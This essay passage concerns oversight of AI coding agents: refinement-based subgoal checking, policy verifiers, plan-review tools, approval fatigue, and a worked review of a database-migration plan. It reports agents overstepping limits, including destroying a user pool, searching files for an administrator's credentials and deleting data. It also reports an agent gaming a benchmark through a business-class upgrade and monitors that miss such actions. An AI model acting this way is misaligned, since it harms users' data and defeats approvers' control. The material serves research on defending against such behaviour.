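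Tang and colleagues describe one real loss in more detail. A developer wanted people to be able to log in to an application without a password. A cloud service stored the application's user accounts in a "user pool", which was configured by a file. The agent's edit to this file made the service replace the pool, which destroyed the existing users' data. The agent then changed the settings again, and an error message showed that the new version would have deleted the pool a second time. After the developer swore at it at some length, the agent conceded that it needed to stop changing the pool's configuration entirely.

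Nobody had told the agent to keep the existing accounts, and nobody would have thought it necessary. Changing the login settings is an obvious way to add a new kind of login, so a detailed plan might well have included the line "update the user pool configuration". Most approvers would have taken that for added detail, unless they knew that this setting can't be changed without replacing the pool. The developer undid the code changes, had to recover the accounts by hand, and told the agent to stop implementing and only plan the recovery.

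## Checking an agent's new subgoals against the approved task

Researchers can count a coding agent's overeager actions only if they decide beforehand what each request authorizes. If an approver described a task just as precisely, a program could compare the agent's plan with that description before the agent acted. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) presents a prototype of such a program. It checks every new subgoal, a smaller goal that the agent sets itself to finish the task. The check relies on refinement, a method computer scientists developed decades ago for comparing a detailed program with a short description of what it should do.

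### Refinement in programming and planning

In stepwise refinement, a programmer starts with a short description of a program and replaces it with more detailed ones, one design decision at a time, until a computer can run the result. Ralph-Johan Back worked out in a 1978 doctoral thesis when such a replacement is correct. The detailed description must permit nothing that the coarser one forbade, and it must still meet the coarser one's duties. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, describe this as a matching exercise, in which everything the detailed description allows to happen corresponds to something that the coarse description allows. Written with sets, the rule is

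allowed by the detailed plan ⊆ allowed by the coarse plan,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The coarse plan for the database move allows a faithful copy made with any suitable program. A detailed plan that names one program allows fewer things, all of which the coarse plan allowed too. A plan that splits the address field allows something new, so it isn't a refinement. The nested ranges for the reliability target follow the same rule with numbers.

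If each revision of a plan stays within the scope of the one before, the last must stay within the scope of the first. The plan therefore can't drift beyond its original scope through a series of small changes, as a budget can grow well past its original amount when only the size of each increase is limited.

A plan to do nothing would pass a test of containment alone, because it breaks no prohibition. The definition therefore also mentions duties. A team that never switches the application over fails in its duty, even if it stays within its limits.

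*The Shadow Knows* (Morgan, 2007) describes stepwise refinement as an ideal that developers almost never fully achieve, because requirements are vague and keep changing. Requests to AI agents are usually vaguer than software specifications.

Hierarchical task network planning is a related technique in which a program breaks a large task into successively smaller ones, using methods supplied by domain experts. Zhu and Wang point out that the people running such a planner trust its methods. An agent built on a language model, however, makes up its own subgoals as it works and changes them when an operation fails or it learns something new. Nobody has vetted those subgoals in advance, and hierarchical planning provides no test of whether the approver authorized them.

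### What the approver accepts

In the scheme, the approver accepts a "root task contract", a structured description that a program can check. It has five main parts. Zhu and Wang illustrate the problem with a failed deployment, meaning that a company tried to put a new version of its software into service and something went wrong. An agent has to find out why. In the table, the resources and the completion condition are invented to fill out their example:

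| Part of the contract | Symbol | In the deployment example |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted sequences of effects | L | Select unreviewed code, record a review, route live traffic to it; or just route live traffic |
| Forbidden states | B | Live traffic reaches selected code that nobody has reviewed |
| Resources | R | One application and its two servers |
| Duties | O | Review the selected code before it goes live |
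| Condition for completion | Q | The cause of the failure is known and reviewed code is running |

An effect is a change outside the agent, such as routing customers' requests to a different version of the program. The agent can reason about anything, but it needs permission for effects and for any subgoal that could lead to them. It must submit each subgoal in the same structured form as the contract. It may attach an explanation in ordinary language, which the checker ignores. The agent may carry out only the sequences on the permitted list.

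### Permitted steps that are forbidden together

While diagnosing the failure, the agent may select unreviewed code, perhaps to try out a fix. It may also route live traffic. If it does both without a review in between, customers end up using code that nobody has checked. Two sequences show the difference:

- **Legitimate:** select unreviewed code, record a review, route live traffic.
- **Drifted:** select unreviewed code, route live traffic.

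Many companies control agents with a list of permitted actions, such as the rules that let Claude Code run certain commands without asking. Every action in both sequences would be on the list. Because the list holds no record of what the agent did earlier, it must treat the request to route live traffic the same way in both cases, either allowing the drifted sequence or blocking the legitimate one. Zhu and Wang prove that no fixed list can avoid this, and they note that security researchers have long known that whether to allow an action can depend on what came before it.

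The same thing happens in offices without AI. An accounts clerk may be allowed to add suppliers to the payment system and to approve payments, but not to approve payments to a supplier they have just added. A list of each clerk's permitted actions can't express this rule, because the rule concerns a pair of actions.

Checking the outcome doesn't solve the problem either, because by the time an inspector saw live traffic reaching unreviewed code, customers would already be using it.

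The checker gets around this by working out what the contract still permits at each point. Write *a* for selecting unreviewed code, *b* for recording a review, *c* for routing live traffic and ε for doing nothing. The permitted sequences, including their unfinished beginnings, are

L = {ε, a, ab, abc, c}.

Once the agent has selected the code, it can follow only the sequences that begin with *a*. Removing that first step leaves {ε, b, bc}, so the agent can stop, record a review, or record a review and then route traffic.

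Suppose the agent now replaces its current subgoal with "get production to respond" and plans to route traffic straight away. The new subgoal's possible continuations are {ε, c}. Since *c* is not in {ε, b, bc}, the checker refuses the subgoal before the agent touches any live traffic. A new subgoal with the continuations {ε, b, bc} would pass. Routing traffic was permitted when the task began and will be permitted again after the review.

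### The conditions for a new subgoal

The general rules need more notation. Let *h* be the effects the agent has carried out so far, and h⁻¹L the sequences the contract still permits after them. The subscript n marks the new subgoal, and p marks its parent, the goal it serves. Kₙ is the set of everything the agent might do next under the new subgoal, and Kₚ is what the parent still permits. Similarly, Rₙ stands for the new subgoal's resources and Rₚ for the parent's.

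| Condition | In symbols | A subgoal that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could do only what the parent and the original task still permit | Kₙ ⊆ Kₚ ∩ h⁻¹L | Route traffic without a review |
| No forbidden state is reachable at any point | For every beginning v of every sequence in Kₙ, Post(s, v) ∩ B = ∅ | Expose unreviewed code for a minute and then withdraw it |
| Resources do not grow | Rₙ ⊆ Rₚ and Rₙ ⊆ R | Repair one customer's account by resetting all of them |
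| No duty disappears | Oₙ = Oₚ minus duties with accepted proof of performance | Continue without the duty to review |
| Completing the parts completes the whole | Every way of finishing the parts makes Qₚ true | Count the job as done when production responds |

Post(s, v) is the set of all states the system could be in if it starts in its present state *s* and the agent carries out *v*. ∩ gives the elements two sets share, and ∅ is the empty set, so the second row requires that none of those states be forbidden. The checker tests every beginning of a sequence because the agent might crash or lose its connection halfway through. In the deployment example, the rule about forbidden states overlaps with the rule about permitted sequences. The forbidden-state rule matters more when the same effect can have several outcomes, because the checker then has to test all of them.

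Comparing the subgoal with the original task as well as with its parent protects the approver if an earlier check was wrong. If every earlier check was correct, the parent already lies inside the original task, but if one was wrong, the parent may lie outside it. The comparison with the original task also means that the agent can never justify a subgoal just by pointing to the previous one.

The prototype's resource check compares lists of names. It would catch an agent that moved to a third server not named in the contract. It doesn't add up spending, so the $1,000 limit for the database move would have to go elsewhere in the contract, for example as a forbidden state in which total spending exceeds that amount.

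The last row prevents the agent from replacing a goal with an easier one. For example, a system can respond to requests while the cause of its failure remains unknown. The row also catches omissions, because the checker rejects a subgoal if all its parts could finish without anyone finding the cause. Tracing downwards in aviation software catches similar omissions, such as a heater with no warning for the pilots.

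The agent must ask for permission to combine approved subgoals before running them in parallel, because subgoals that pass separately might not pass together. For example, one might select unreviewed code while another routes traffic. When the agent asks, the checker examines every order in which the subgoals' steps could occur.

An approval can also go out of date, because it applies to a particular version of the company's policy, the plan and the relevant facts. If the company tightens its policy, or someone else changes the servers, the agent must get the subgoal approved again before its next effect. A separate check just before each effect confirms that the current approval covers it. If the checker can't reach a decision, it blocks the agent.

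Within these rules, the agent can change its method, hand a subgoal to another agent or recover from a failed step, but it can't change the contract. If the task has to change, the approver must accept a new contract, and the checker treats the work as a new job. In OpenAI's simulation of the missing virtual machines, the contract would have named the original three as resources. A subgoal to delete substitutes would have failed the check, and the agent would have had to go back to the user.

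Zhu and Wang prove that under this scheme the agent's effects always stay within a permitted sequence and never lead to a forbidden state that the model includes. The proof assumes that every protected effect goes through the checker, that the effect carried out is the one the checker approved, and that the model covers all the consequences that matter to the contract. They also prove that if everything in the model is finite, the checker always finishes and approves exactly the subgoals that meet the conditions.

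### Results on 96 constructed cases

To test the prototype, Zhu and Wang wrote 48 pairs of cases in software, data, administration and infrastructure work. Both cases in a pair had the same contract, starting point and tools, but the agent's new subgoals stayed within the contract in one case and drifted outside it in the other. The prototype completed all 48 legitimate cases. It never let the system reach a forbidden state in the 48 drifted cases, refusing a subgoal or an effect in 43 of them and requiring a new approval in the other five.

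They also ran the cases through simpler controls, all of which completed the 48 legitimate cases too. The differences were in the drifted ones:

| Control | Stopped in time | Noticed too late | Never noticed | Reached a forbidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | 4 | 0 | 44 | 33 |
| Check of the final state | 4 | 33 | 11 | 33 |
| Check of complete sequences | 37 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
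| Full set of conditions | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The check of complete sequences was a strong competitor, with access to the permitted sequences, the forbidden states, and the agent's whole history and planned actions. It missed eleven cases, none of which reached a forbidden state. In five, the agent took on more resources than the contract allowed. In another five, it relied on an outdated approval. In the last, it combined parallel parts without showing that it had considered every possible order.

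The sequence check could hardly have objected to those eleven cases, because Zhu and Wang had not given it information about resources, versions or combined parts. The cases therefore don't show that the check was badly designed. Zhu and Wang say the comparison shows what the extra conditions cover but doesn't establish that their system beats other monitors. Whether the extra cases matter depends on what the approver cares about. An agent that gains access to all customer accounts while fixing one may do no damage, but most approvers would still want to know about it.

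The perfect score is good evidence that the checker implements its rules, and a second, separately written checker agreed with it on all 96 cases. The score doesn't measure how often real agents drift or how well the rules would describe a real job. Zhu and Wang built the cases themselves, in small domains where every state and effect is known, and no language model had to come up with a plan. They worked out the right answers from the same kind of formal rules that the checker applies. Half of the 48 templates took their general shape from public benchmarks, but the subgoals were written for the study, and only 25 distinct structures remained after names and other surface details were removed.

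The 48 completed cases have a similar limitation, because in each one the contract already covered the legitimate continuation. In real work, an agent will also need steps that the contract's author didn't think of, such as the extra storage for the customer records. The checker would refuse those steps and send the agent back to the approver. That may be the right result for extra storage at $300, but an approver who gets forty such requests a day will probably start approving them without careful review.

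### Parallel work and the number of possible orders

Examining every order is quick for a simple plan. For the small plans in the main timing test, the prototype typically checked a subgoal in less than a tenth of a millisecond. But if parts of a plan can run in parallel, the number of orders grows very fast. Suppose that three independent parts have four steps each. The steps within a part must stay in order, but the parts can mix in any way. The number of combined sequences is

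(4 + 4 + 4)! / (4! × 4! × 4!) = 479,001,600 / 13,824 = 34,650,

where 4! means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Two such parts can mix in only 70 ways, but four can mix in more than 63 million.

The prototype stops at 4,096 combined sequences and blocks the plan instead of checking a sample. It also limits each approved subgoal to 256 possible continuations. Two independent six-step parts can be interleaved in 924 ways, which would exceed that second limit, although twelve steps is a short plan for an agent that spends an hour on a coding task.

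Requiring the agent to finish each part before starting the next leaves only one order to check, though the work takes longer. A more sophisticated checker could also recognize steps that don't affect one another and check them in just one order. For example, if one part renames a test file and another updates a help page, it doesn't matter which happens first. Zhu and Wang recommend such methods for larger systems but did not build them.

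The contract also needs a manageable list of effects. "Route live traffic" is easy to define and easy for a company's deployment system to control. But a coding agent with a shell can run almost any command, and nobody could list them all with their consequences. Zhu and Wang suggest placing the checker where companies already control important operations, such as in systems that release software or process payments. That would leave most of a coding agent's work unchecked, but it would cover some of the actions an approver is most likely to regret.

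### Soteria and company policy

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested a related system with real language models. Before using any tools, the agent writes its plan in a small formal language. A verifier program then tries to prove that every tool call will have valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every possible path through it follows the company's policy.

In one example, a customer wants to cancel an airline booking. The agent plans to look up the booking, check that the customer made it within the last 24 hours, and cancel it. But the airline's policy also requires the agent to confirm that the passenger hasn't already flown part of the trip. The verifier finds that this check is missing and returns the plan to the agent for repair before anything happens to the booking.

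The agent may still depart from an approved plan, even one with a mathematical proof attached, so a monitor checks each tool call just before the agent makes it. On 50 airline tasks, agents that wrote verified plans but had no monitor broke the rules 12 times with GPT-5.4-mini and 22 times with Gemini 3 Flash.

With the monitor on, Soteria had no violations in 207 tasks with any of four language models. This was close to guaranteed, because the monitor blocks any call that would break a rule and the researchers scored the agents on the same rules. More surprisingly, the agents also finished more tasks. On the airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88 percent without breaking a rule, compared with 56 percent under the best alternative. On tasks for an online shop, the figures were 90.4 and 46.5 percent. When the monitor blocked a call, the agent could consult its plan for another way to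 proceed.

In the same tests, an unguarded agent took permitted steps that added up to something the company didn't want. A booking wasn't eligible for cancellation, so the agent upgraded it to business class, which can be cancelled, and then cancelled it. The benchmark gave the agent full marks because its final check tested only whether the cancellation had gone through.

Unlike Zhu and Wang's prototype, Soteria checks against rules from the company's policy, which apply to every customer and don't record what a particular customer approved. Suppose a passenger asks to cancel one booking and the agent cancels two, both of which meet the airline's conditions. The agent could have followed every cancellation rule and still gone well beyond the request. To catch that, someone would have to turn the request itself into a structure to check against.

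### Turning a request into a contract

Policies are easier to translate than requests because someone has already written them down carefully, but the translation can still go wrong. For Soteria, He and colleagues drafted the rules with a language model and then checked them against the policies clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of the three sets of tasks and produced 98 formulas in all. When they audited the results, they still found some rules encoded wrongly and others missing, which they fixed. A verifier can't detect such mistakes because it only checks plans against the rules it is given. If a formula permits refunds that the policy forbids, the verifier will approve plans that issue them.

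Spending a few hours on the contract makes sense for an airline that will use the same rules for thousands of customers, but not for a developer who wants an agent to tidy up a folder. The agent or another language model could draft the contract in seconds, and Zhu and Wang allow this as long as a person or a trusted service approves the draft before it takes effect. But the approver then has to review a formal document full of sequences and conditions, and can miss an error in it as easily as they could miss the new address fields on page 14 of a detailed plan. The error would be harder to correct later, because every subsequent check would use the contract as its baseline.

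Translation also forces someone to settle doubtful cases early. In the database move, the agent may email every customer only if the contract contains a sequence that includes that step; otherwise, the checker will refuse. Whoever writes the list of sequences makes that decision, perhaps without noticing. A refusal at least lets the approver consider the question before the email is sent.

The contract must describe both what the approver wants and how the world works. In the case of the developer who wanted logins without passwords, an ordinary change to a settings file made the cloud service replace its store of user accounts. An approver could easily have made "existing accounts are lost" a forbidden state, but the plan would still have passed every condition unless the checker's model included the fact that this change replaces the store. An engineer who knew enough to model that setting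 correctly would probably not have needed the checker to find the problem.

Even a perfect translation covers only what the approver asked for. The agent moving the customer records could switch the application over on Saturday night, in the middle of the company's biggest sale, and still pass the check. Zhu and Wang state that their system doesn't guarantee that the approver chose a sensible contract. The system also assumes a single approver. In the software project where the sales manager's new features pushed out the finance director's audit log, the two would have had to agree on one contract first, and most of their dispute would have been about its contents.

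### When a valid refinement reveals a secret

Narrowing a plan can defeat some unstated wishes even though every remaining option was permitted from the start. Confidentiality is the best-known case. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) credits a 1989 paper by Jacob with showing that a correct refinement can lose the security of the original description. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) still lists this loss of security among the main difficulties in proving that large systems keep information secret.

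In a short example from Morgan, a coarse program may output any value, including a secret. A detailed program that outputs the secret is a correct refinement, because the coarse program allowed that choice. Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox.

The same thing could happen in ordinary work. A company lets an agent choose any eight-digit number as the reference on each parcel, and the agent uses the customer's date of birth. Every date of birth written as eight digits is an eight-digit number, so

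{the customer's date of birth} ⊆ {all eight-digit numbers},

and the detailed plan lies inside the coarse one. But now everyone who handles the parcel can read the date of birth. An approver who saw only the rule "any eight-digit number" would have had no reason to worry about privacy.

Removing options normally makes a plan safer. If no permitted number is dangerous, a plan that uses only some of them isn't dangerous either. Secrecy is different because it depends on the options the agent didn't take. The courier learns nothing about the customer from a random reference, since it could just as well have been any other number. When the agent always uses the date of birth, that uncertainty disappears. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) makes the general point that refinement aims to preserve the properties that a specification describes, but not the properties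 of the specification itself. The uncertainty about the number was a property of the coarse plan itself, and nobody had written it down as a requirement.

Morgan's solution adds a condition to ordinary refinement. It tracks the values of each secret that an outsider would still consider possible, and rejects a refinement that leaves fewer of them than the original did. The courier can't rule out any date of birth from a random reference, but the agent's version leaves only one possible date, so the refinement fails. The condition rejects some detailed plans that would otherwise pass, but it applies only to data that someone has marked as secret.

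None of Zhu and Wang's conditions concerns what an outsider could infer. If the contract for the database move lets the agent choose any settings for the new server, the agent is allowed to switch on the free analytics service, which sends out the customer records. The approver could have ruled this out with a single forbidden state, "customer records leave the company", but would have had to think of it before anyone knew that the server came with an analytics service.

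## Reviewing an AI agent's detailed plan line by line

Most people who use coding agents type a request, get back a plan in ordinary language, and decide whether to approve it, without ever writing a formal contract for the task. By late 2026, most well-known coding products offered some version of this process.

### What the user sees, and what approval permits

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, explores the project and writes a plan, normally without editing the user's code. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user then has three main choices: approve the plan and let an automatic check review the agent's actions, approve it and review each edit by hand, or keep planning. The user can also edit the plan in a text editor before choosing.

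Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, shows a "Review Plan" card where users can comment on the plan, send it back, reject it, approve it without starting work, or start work with more or less supervision. Microsoft's *Plan work with agents in VS Code* gives reviewers a checklist that begins with whether the plan solves the requested problem and leaves out unrelated changes. The agent from Salesforce, a business software company, lists "Non-Goals" as well as goals. This helps with scope, but the list can contain only exclusions that the agent or the user thought of.

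When users approve a plan, they often also decide how closely they will supervise the work. In Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, the option a user picks to accept the plan determines whether the agent must ask before each edit. This permission applies to kinds of action rather than to the plan's steps, so if the user picks Claude Code's automatic option, the agent can edit almost any file in its working folder, whether or not the plan mentions it. Microsoft warns users that approving a plan and approving the agent's actions are separate decisions.

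A plan can also be approved without anyone reading it. Google's coding agent Jules shows its steps and assumptions next to an approve button, but according to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, it eventually approves the plan itself if the user goes elsewhere. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) describes a second agent that criticizes plans no person will review, and reports 9.5 percent fewer failed tasks. This reduction is useful, but overstepping can also make a plan more likely to succeed. For example, deleting old backups to make room for a copy makes the copying less likely to fail.

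Changes made after approval don't reliably come back to the user. Claude Code leaves plan mode once the user approves a plan, and the user has to turn it back on to get another. The *Plan Mode* guide for Cursor, another coding tool, advises users who dislike the result to undo the changes, refine the plan and run it again. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes an agent that can return to planning on its own when a task looks ambiguous, but only if it notices the ambiguity. If an agent finds that its approach doesn't work and switches to another, the user may see the new approach only as a request to run one command or as a log entry.

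Plannotator, an open-source tool for reviewing agents' plans, has a better rule, which is to treat a changed plan as a new proposal, look at the differences and decide again. The reviewer should also compare the new version with the coarse plan, since small differences can add up across versions.

### Checking the plan and checking the actions

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) evaluates agents by comparing their goals, plans and actions (GPA). "Plan Quality" measures how well the plan fits the goal, and "Plan Adherence" measures how well the actions fit the plan. An agent that faithfully carries out a bad plan scores well only on adherence. If an agent gets a good plan approved and then uses a password the plan didn't mention, it scores well on quality but loses points on adherence.

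Jia and colleagues define a good plan as an efficient one, with the fewest useful steps and the right tool for each. An approver needs a stricter standard and has to compare the plan with what they accepted, because an efficient plan can still exceed it. The plan for the database move has to fit all five lines, including the thirty days and the $1,000.

The researchers had AI judges look for 281 errors that people had marked in 59 recorded runs of a research agent. Only 14 of these errors were faults in the plan. The plan-quality judge found 10 of them and raised 17 apparent false alarms. The adherence judge found 58 of its 65 errors. The plan-quality judge was also the least consistent when the researchers repeated the test. Fourteen errors are too few to prove much, and some of the false alarms may have been real errors that people missed. But the results give an approver little reason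 to leave the comparison of plan and goal to an AI judge.

Reviewers also take a risk when they approve a poor plan and assume the agent will fix it. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) reports on 21,120 runs of a coding agent under different plans. Regular reminders of the plan reduced violations and helped the agent solve more problems, but a poor plan led to worse results than no plan.

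To check the agent's actions, a reviewer goes through its log and matches each action that had a lasting effect to a step they accepted. They check any action without a matching step against the coarse plan, as if the agent had just proposed it. This takes time, and developers use shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. In the database move, the application could pass every test on Sunday morning even though the agent had emailed every customer without permission.

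### A ten-step plan for the database move

Suppose the company gives an agent the five-line coarse plan, an ordinary login for each server and access to the application's settings. The new server costs $600. The agent replies with the ten steps in the table below.

For each step, the reviewer asks which approved line it serves, whether the task could be done without it, and what new access, cost or irreversible effect it brings. This procedure combines tests from the contracts, the aviation rules and the research on agents. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and it may be too slow for everyday use or miss things a specialist would catch.

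"Ask" means the coarse plan doesn't give the reviewer enough information to decide. "Change" means the agent may take the step only if the approver agrees to change the coarse plan or the agent's access.

| Step | Approved line it serves | Could the task be done without it? | New access, cost or irreversible effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rent a temporary server for a rehearsal | 3 | Yes, but the first attempt would then be on the live application | $300; a second machine holding customer records | Accept |
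| 2. Delete old backups to free space for the copy | 1, indirectly | Yes, by renting space | Nobody can recover the backups | Change |
| 3. Make an encrypted copy of the database on the new server | 1 | No, though the encryption is optional | A key that someone has to keep safe | Accept |
| 4. Use an administrator's password found in a file to copy two tables that the agent's login can't read | 1 | Yes, if the approver extends the agent's login | Full control of the old server | Change |
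| 5. Rehearse the switch on Friday | 3 | Yes, at more risk | None beyond step 1 | Accept |
| 6. Email all customers about the interruption | 3, arguably | Yes | Nobody can recall the emails | Ask |
| 7. Upgrade the library that draws the sales charts | None | Yes | The charts might stop working | Change |
| 8. On Saturday night, change the application's connection setting to the new server | 3 | No | Reversible, but records added afterwards would need copying back | Accept |
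| 9. Delete the old database on Sunday | None; contradicts 4 | Yes | Nobody can go back to the old database | Change |
| 10. Clean up the environment | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Ask |

The reviewer can accept both the temporary server and the change to the connection setting, although the coarse plan mentions neither. The team points the application at the new server by changing that setting, so line 3 depends on the change. The temporary server brings the total to $900. If the new server had cost $800, the total would be $1,100 and the approver would have to decide on the same rental.

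The request to use the administrator's password is harder to refuse, because without those two tables the copy would be incomplete. But the approver gave the agent a login with limits, and finding a password with more access in a file doesn't remove those limits. Anthropic describes a similar incident, in which an agent hit a login error and started searching files for other credentials. Claude Code's auto mode is meant to block this, because the credentials may belong to a different task. Here the approver can let the agent's own login read the two tables, which grants much less access than control of the server would.

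Renting space would likewise avoid the need to delete the backups, and the budget has $100 left for it. Changing the chart library would be within scope if its current version stopped the application from working with the new server. The agent would then have to state that reason, and the reviewer could check it.

"Clean up the environment" might mean removing the temporary server, which the reviewer would want because it holds customer records, or deleting anything that looks old. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared online copy, but the user may have meant only those on their own machine.

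Approving such a step could also weaken later checks. The auto mode classifier, the AI model that decides which actions to block, missed 17 percent of the 52 real overeager actions in a test. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent. It could make the same mistake with an approved line about cleaning up. The reviewer should ask the agent to replace that line with something like "Delete the temporary server on Monday".

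### The step that isn't there

The plan's worst fault is that approved line 2, "Test the copy", has no step. A reviewer who only reads down the table will miss this, because finding it requires tracing from the approved lines to the steps. Lines 1 and 3 have several steps each. Line 4 requires only that nobody deletes the old database, and line 5 needs some addition.

The rehearsal in step 5 shows whether the application can connect to a new server and work there. It could succeed with a twentieth of the customers missing. To test the copy, the agent should compare the copied records with the originals after step 3 and before step 8. This check is easy to overlook because an agent asked where the test is might point to the rehearsal, and a hurried reviewer might agree.

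Leaving out the test also makes steps 2 and 9 more dangerous together. Step 2 deletes old backups and step 9 deletes the old database, so by Sunday evening the only copy left might be one that nobody has tested. An automatic check that looks at one action at a time could block either deletion, but it has no action to block when the agent never runs the test.

Striking out bad steps can also create omissions. If the reviewer refuses the administrator's password and does nothing else, the agent may copy everything except the two tables. The reviewer therefore needs to go through the five lines again after the agent revises its plan.

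### Two reviewers and one email

Two careful reviewers could agree on most of the table but disagree about the email, with one accepting it as part of line 3 and the other treating it as a change. "Ask" is a sensible verdict because the approver can settle the question in one reply.

One more sentence in the coarse plan would have avoided the question. If the approver had written "Do not contact anyone outside the company without my approval", both reviewers would have treated step 6 as a change. If the approver had written "Email customers two days before the switch", both would have accepted the step, and a plan without it would have had a second omission.

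The sentence settles the matter for the reviewers, but the agent may still ignore it. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared 6,541 sets of agents' code changes with the written instructions in their projects. Average compliance was 59.8 percent for the 2,053 instructions the researchers could check. Agents tended to follow a given instruction either every time or never, so an approver can't assume that they will follow any particular rule about 60 percent of the time. These were mostly standing instructions from public software projects, not limits on a single task, but the reviewer should still check the log for emails.

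Products can enforce some limits. If a user tells Claude Code "don't push" (don't upload its changes), auto mode blocks that action until the user lifts the restriction. But the limit can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to add a rule to the settings.

### How much to ask

The approver could avoid judging any of this in advance by making the agent ask before every step. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from OpenAI's own use of Codex that show how much work this creates. Out of 10,000 actions, 720 would have needed a user's approval under the manual setting. An automatic reviewer refused seven of those. If its decisions were correct, a person reviewing the same requests would have answered about a hundred for each one worth refusing,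 though the automatic reviewer does miss some actions it should refuse.

People respond to this many requests by reading less. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The sample wasn't representative of developers in general, but the result suggests that people who review code carefully don't necessarily review requests the same way.

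An agent that asks for approval more often can therefore be less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion from a model of reviewers who tire, not from an experiment on people. In a made-up example, a job has 100 steps, five of them unauthorized. If the agent asks only about the 20 riskiest steps, which include four of the unauthorized ones, an alert reviewer who catches 90 percent of unauthorized steps will stop between three and four on average. If it asks about all 100 and the reviewer tires and catches only 40 percent, they will stop two on average. Asking about fewer steps loses this advantage if the agent is bad at picking the risky ones, which is a reason to have someone else choose the kinds of steps it must always ask about.

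The wording of the approval request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, including some of those 80, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. An approver can make a decision based on "May I email all customers on Thursday? I can't recall the message", but not on the name of the script that sends the emails.

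An agent planning the database move should only need to ask two questions. If it applied the table's tests to its own draft, it would drop the library upgrade and both deletions, add the missing test, and replace the vague last step with the removal of the temporary server. It could then send the plan and both questions, one about the email and one about access to the two tables, in a single message. It wouldn't need to ask about encryption or the rehearsal.

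The whole job would not have to wait for the answers. The agent could rent the temporary server and prepare the rehearsal while the approver thought about the email. If no answer came by Thursday, the agent should not send the email, whereas approval on a timer would treat the silence as consent. Some customers would then find the application unavailable on Saturday without warning. That is a real drawback of asking, but the company can apologize for it on Monday, and it can't take back an email that the approver would have refused.
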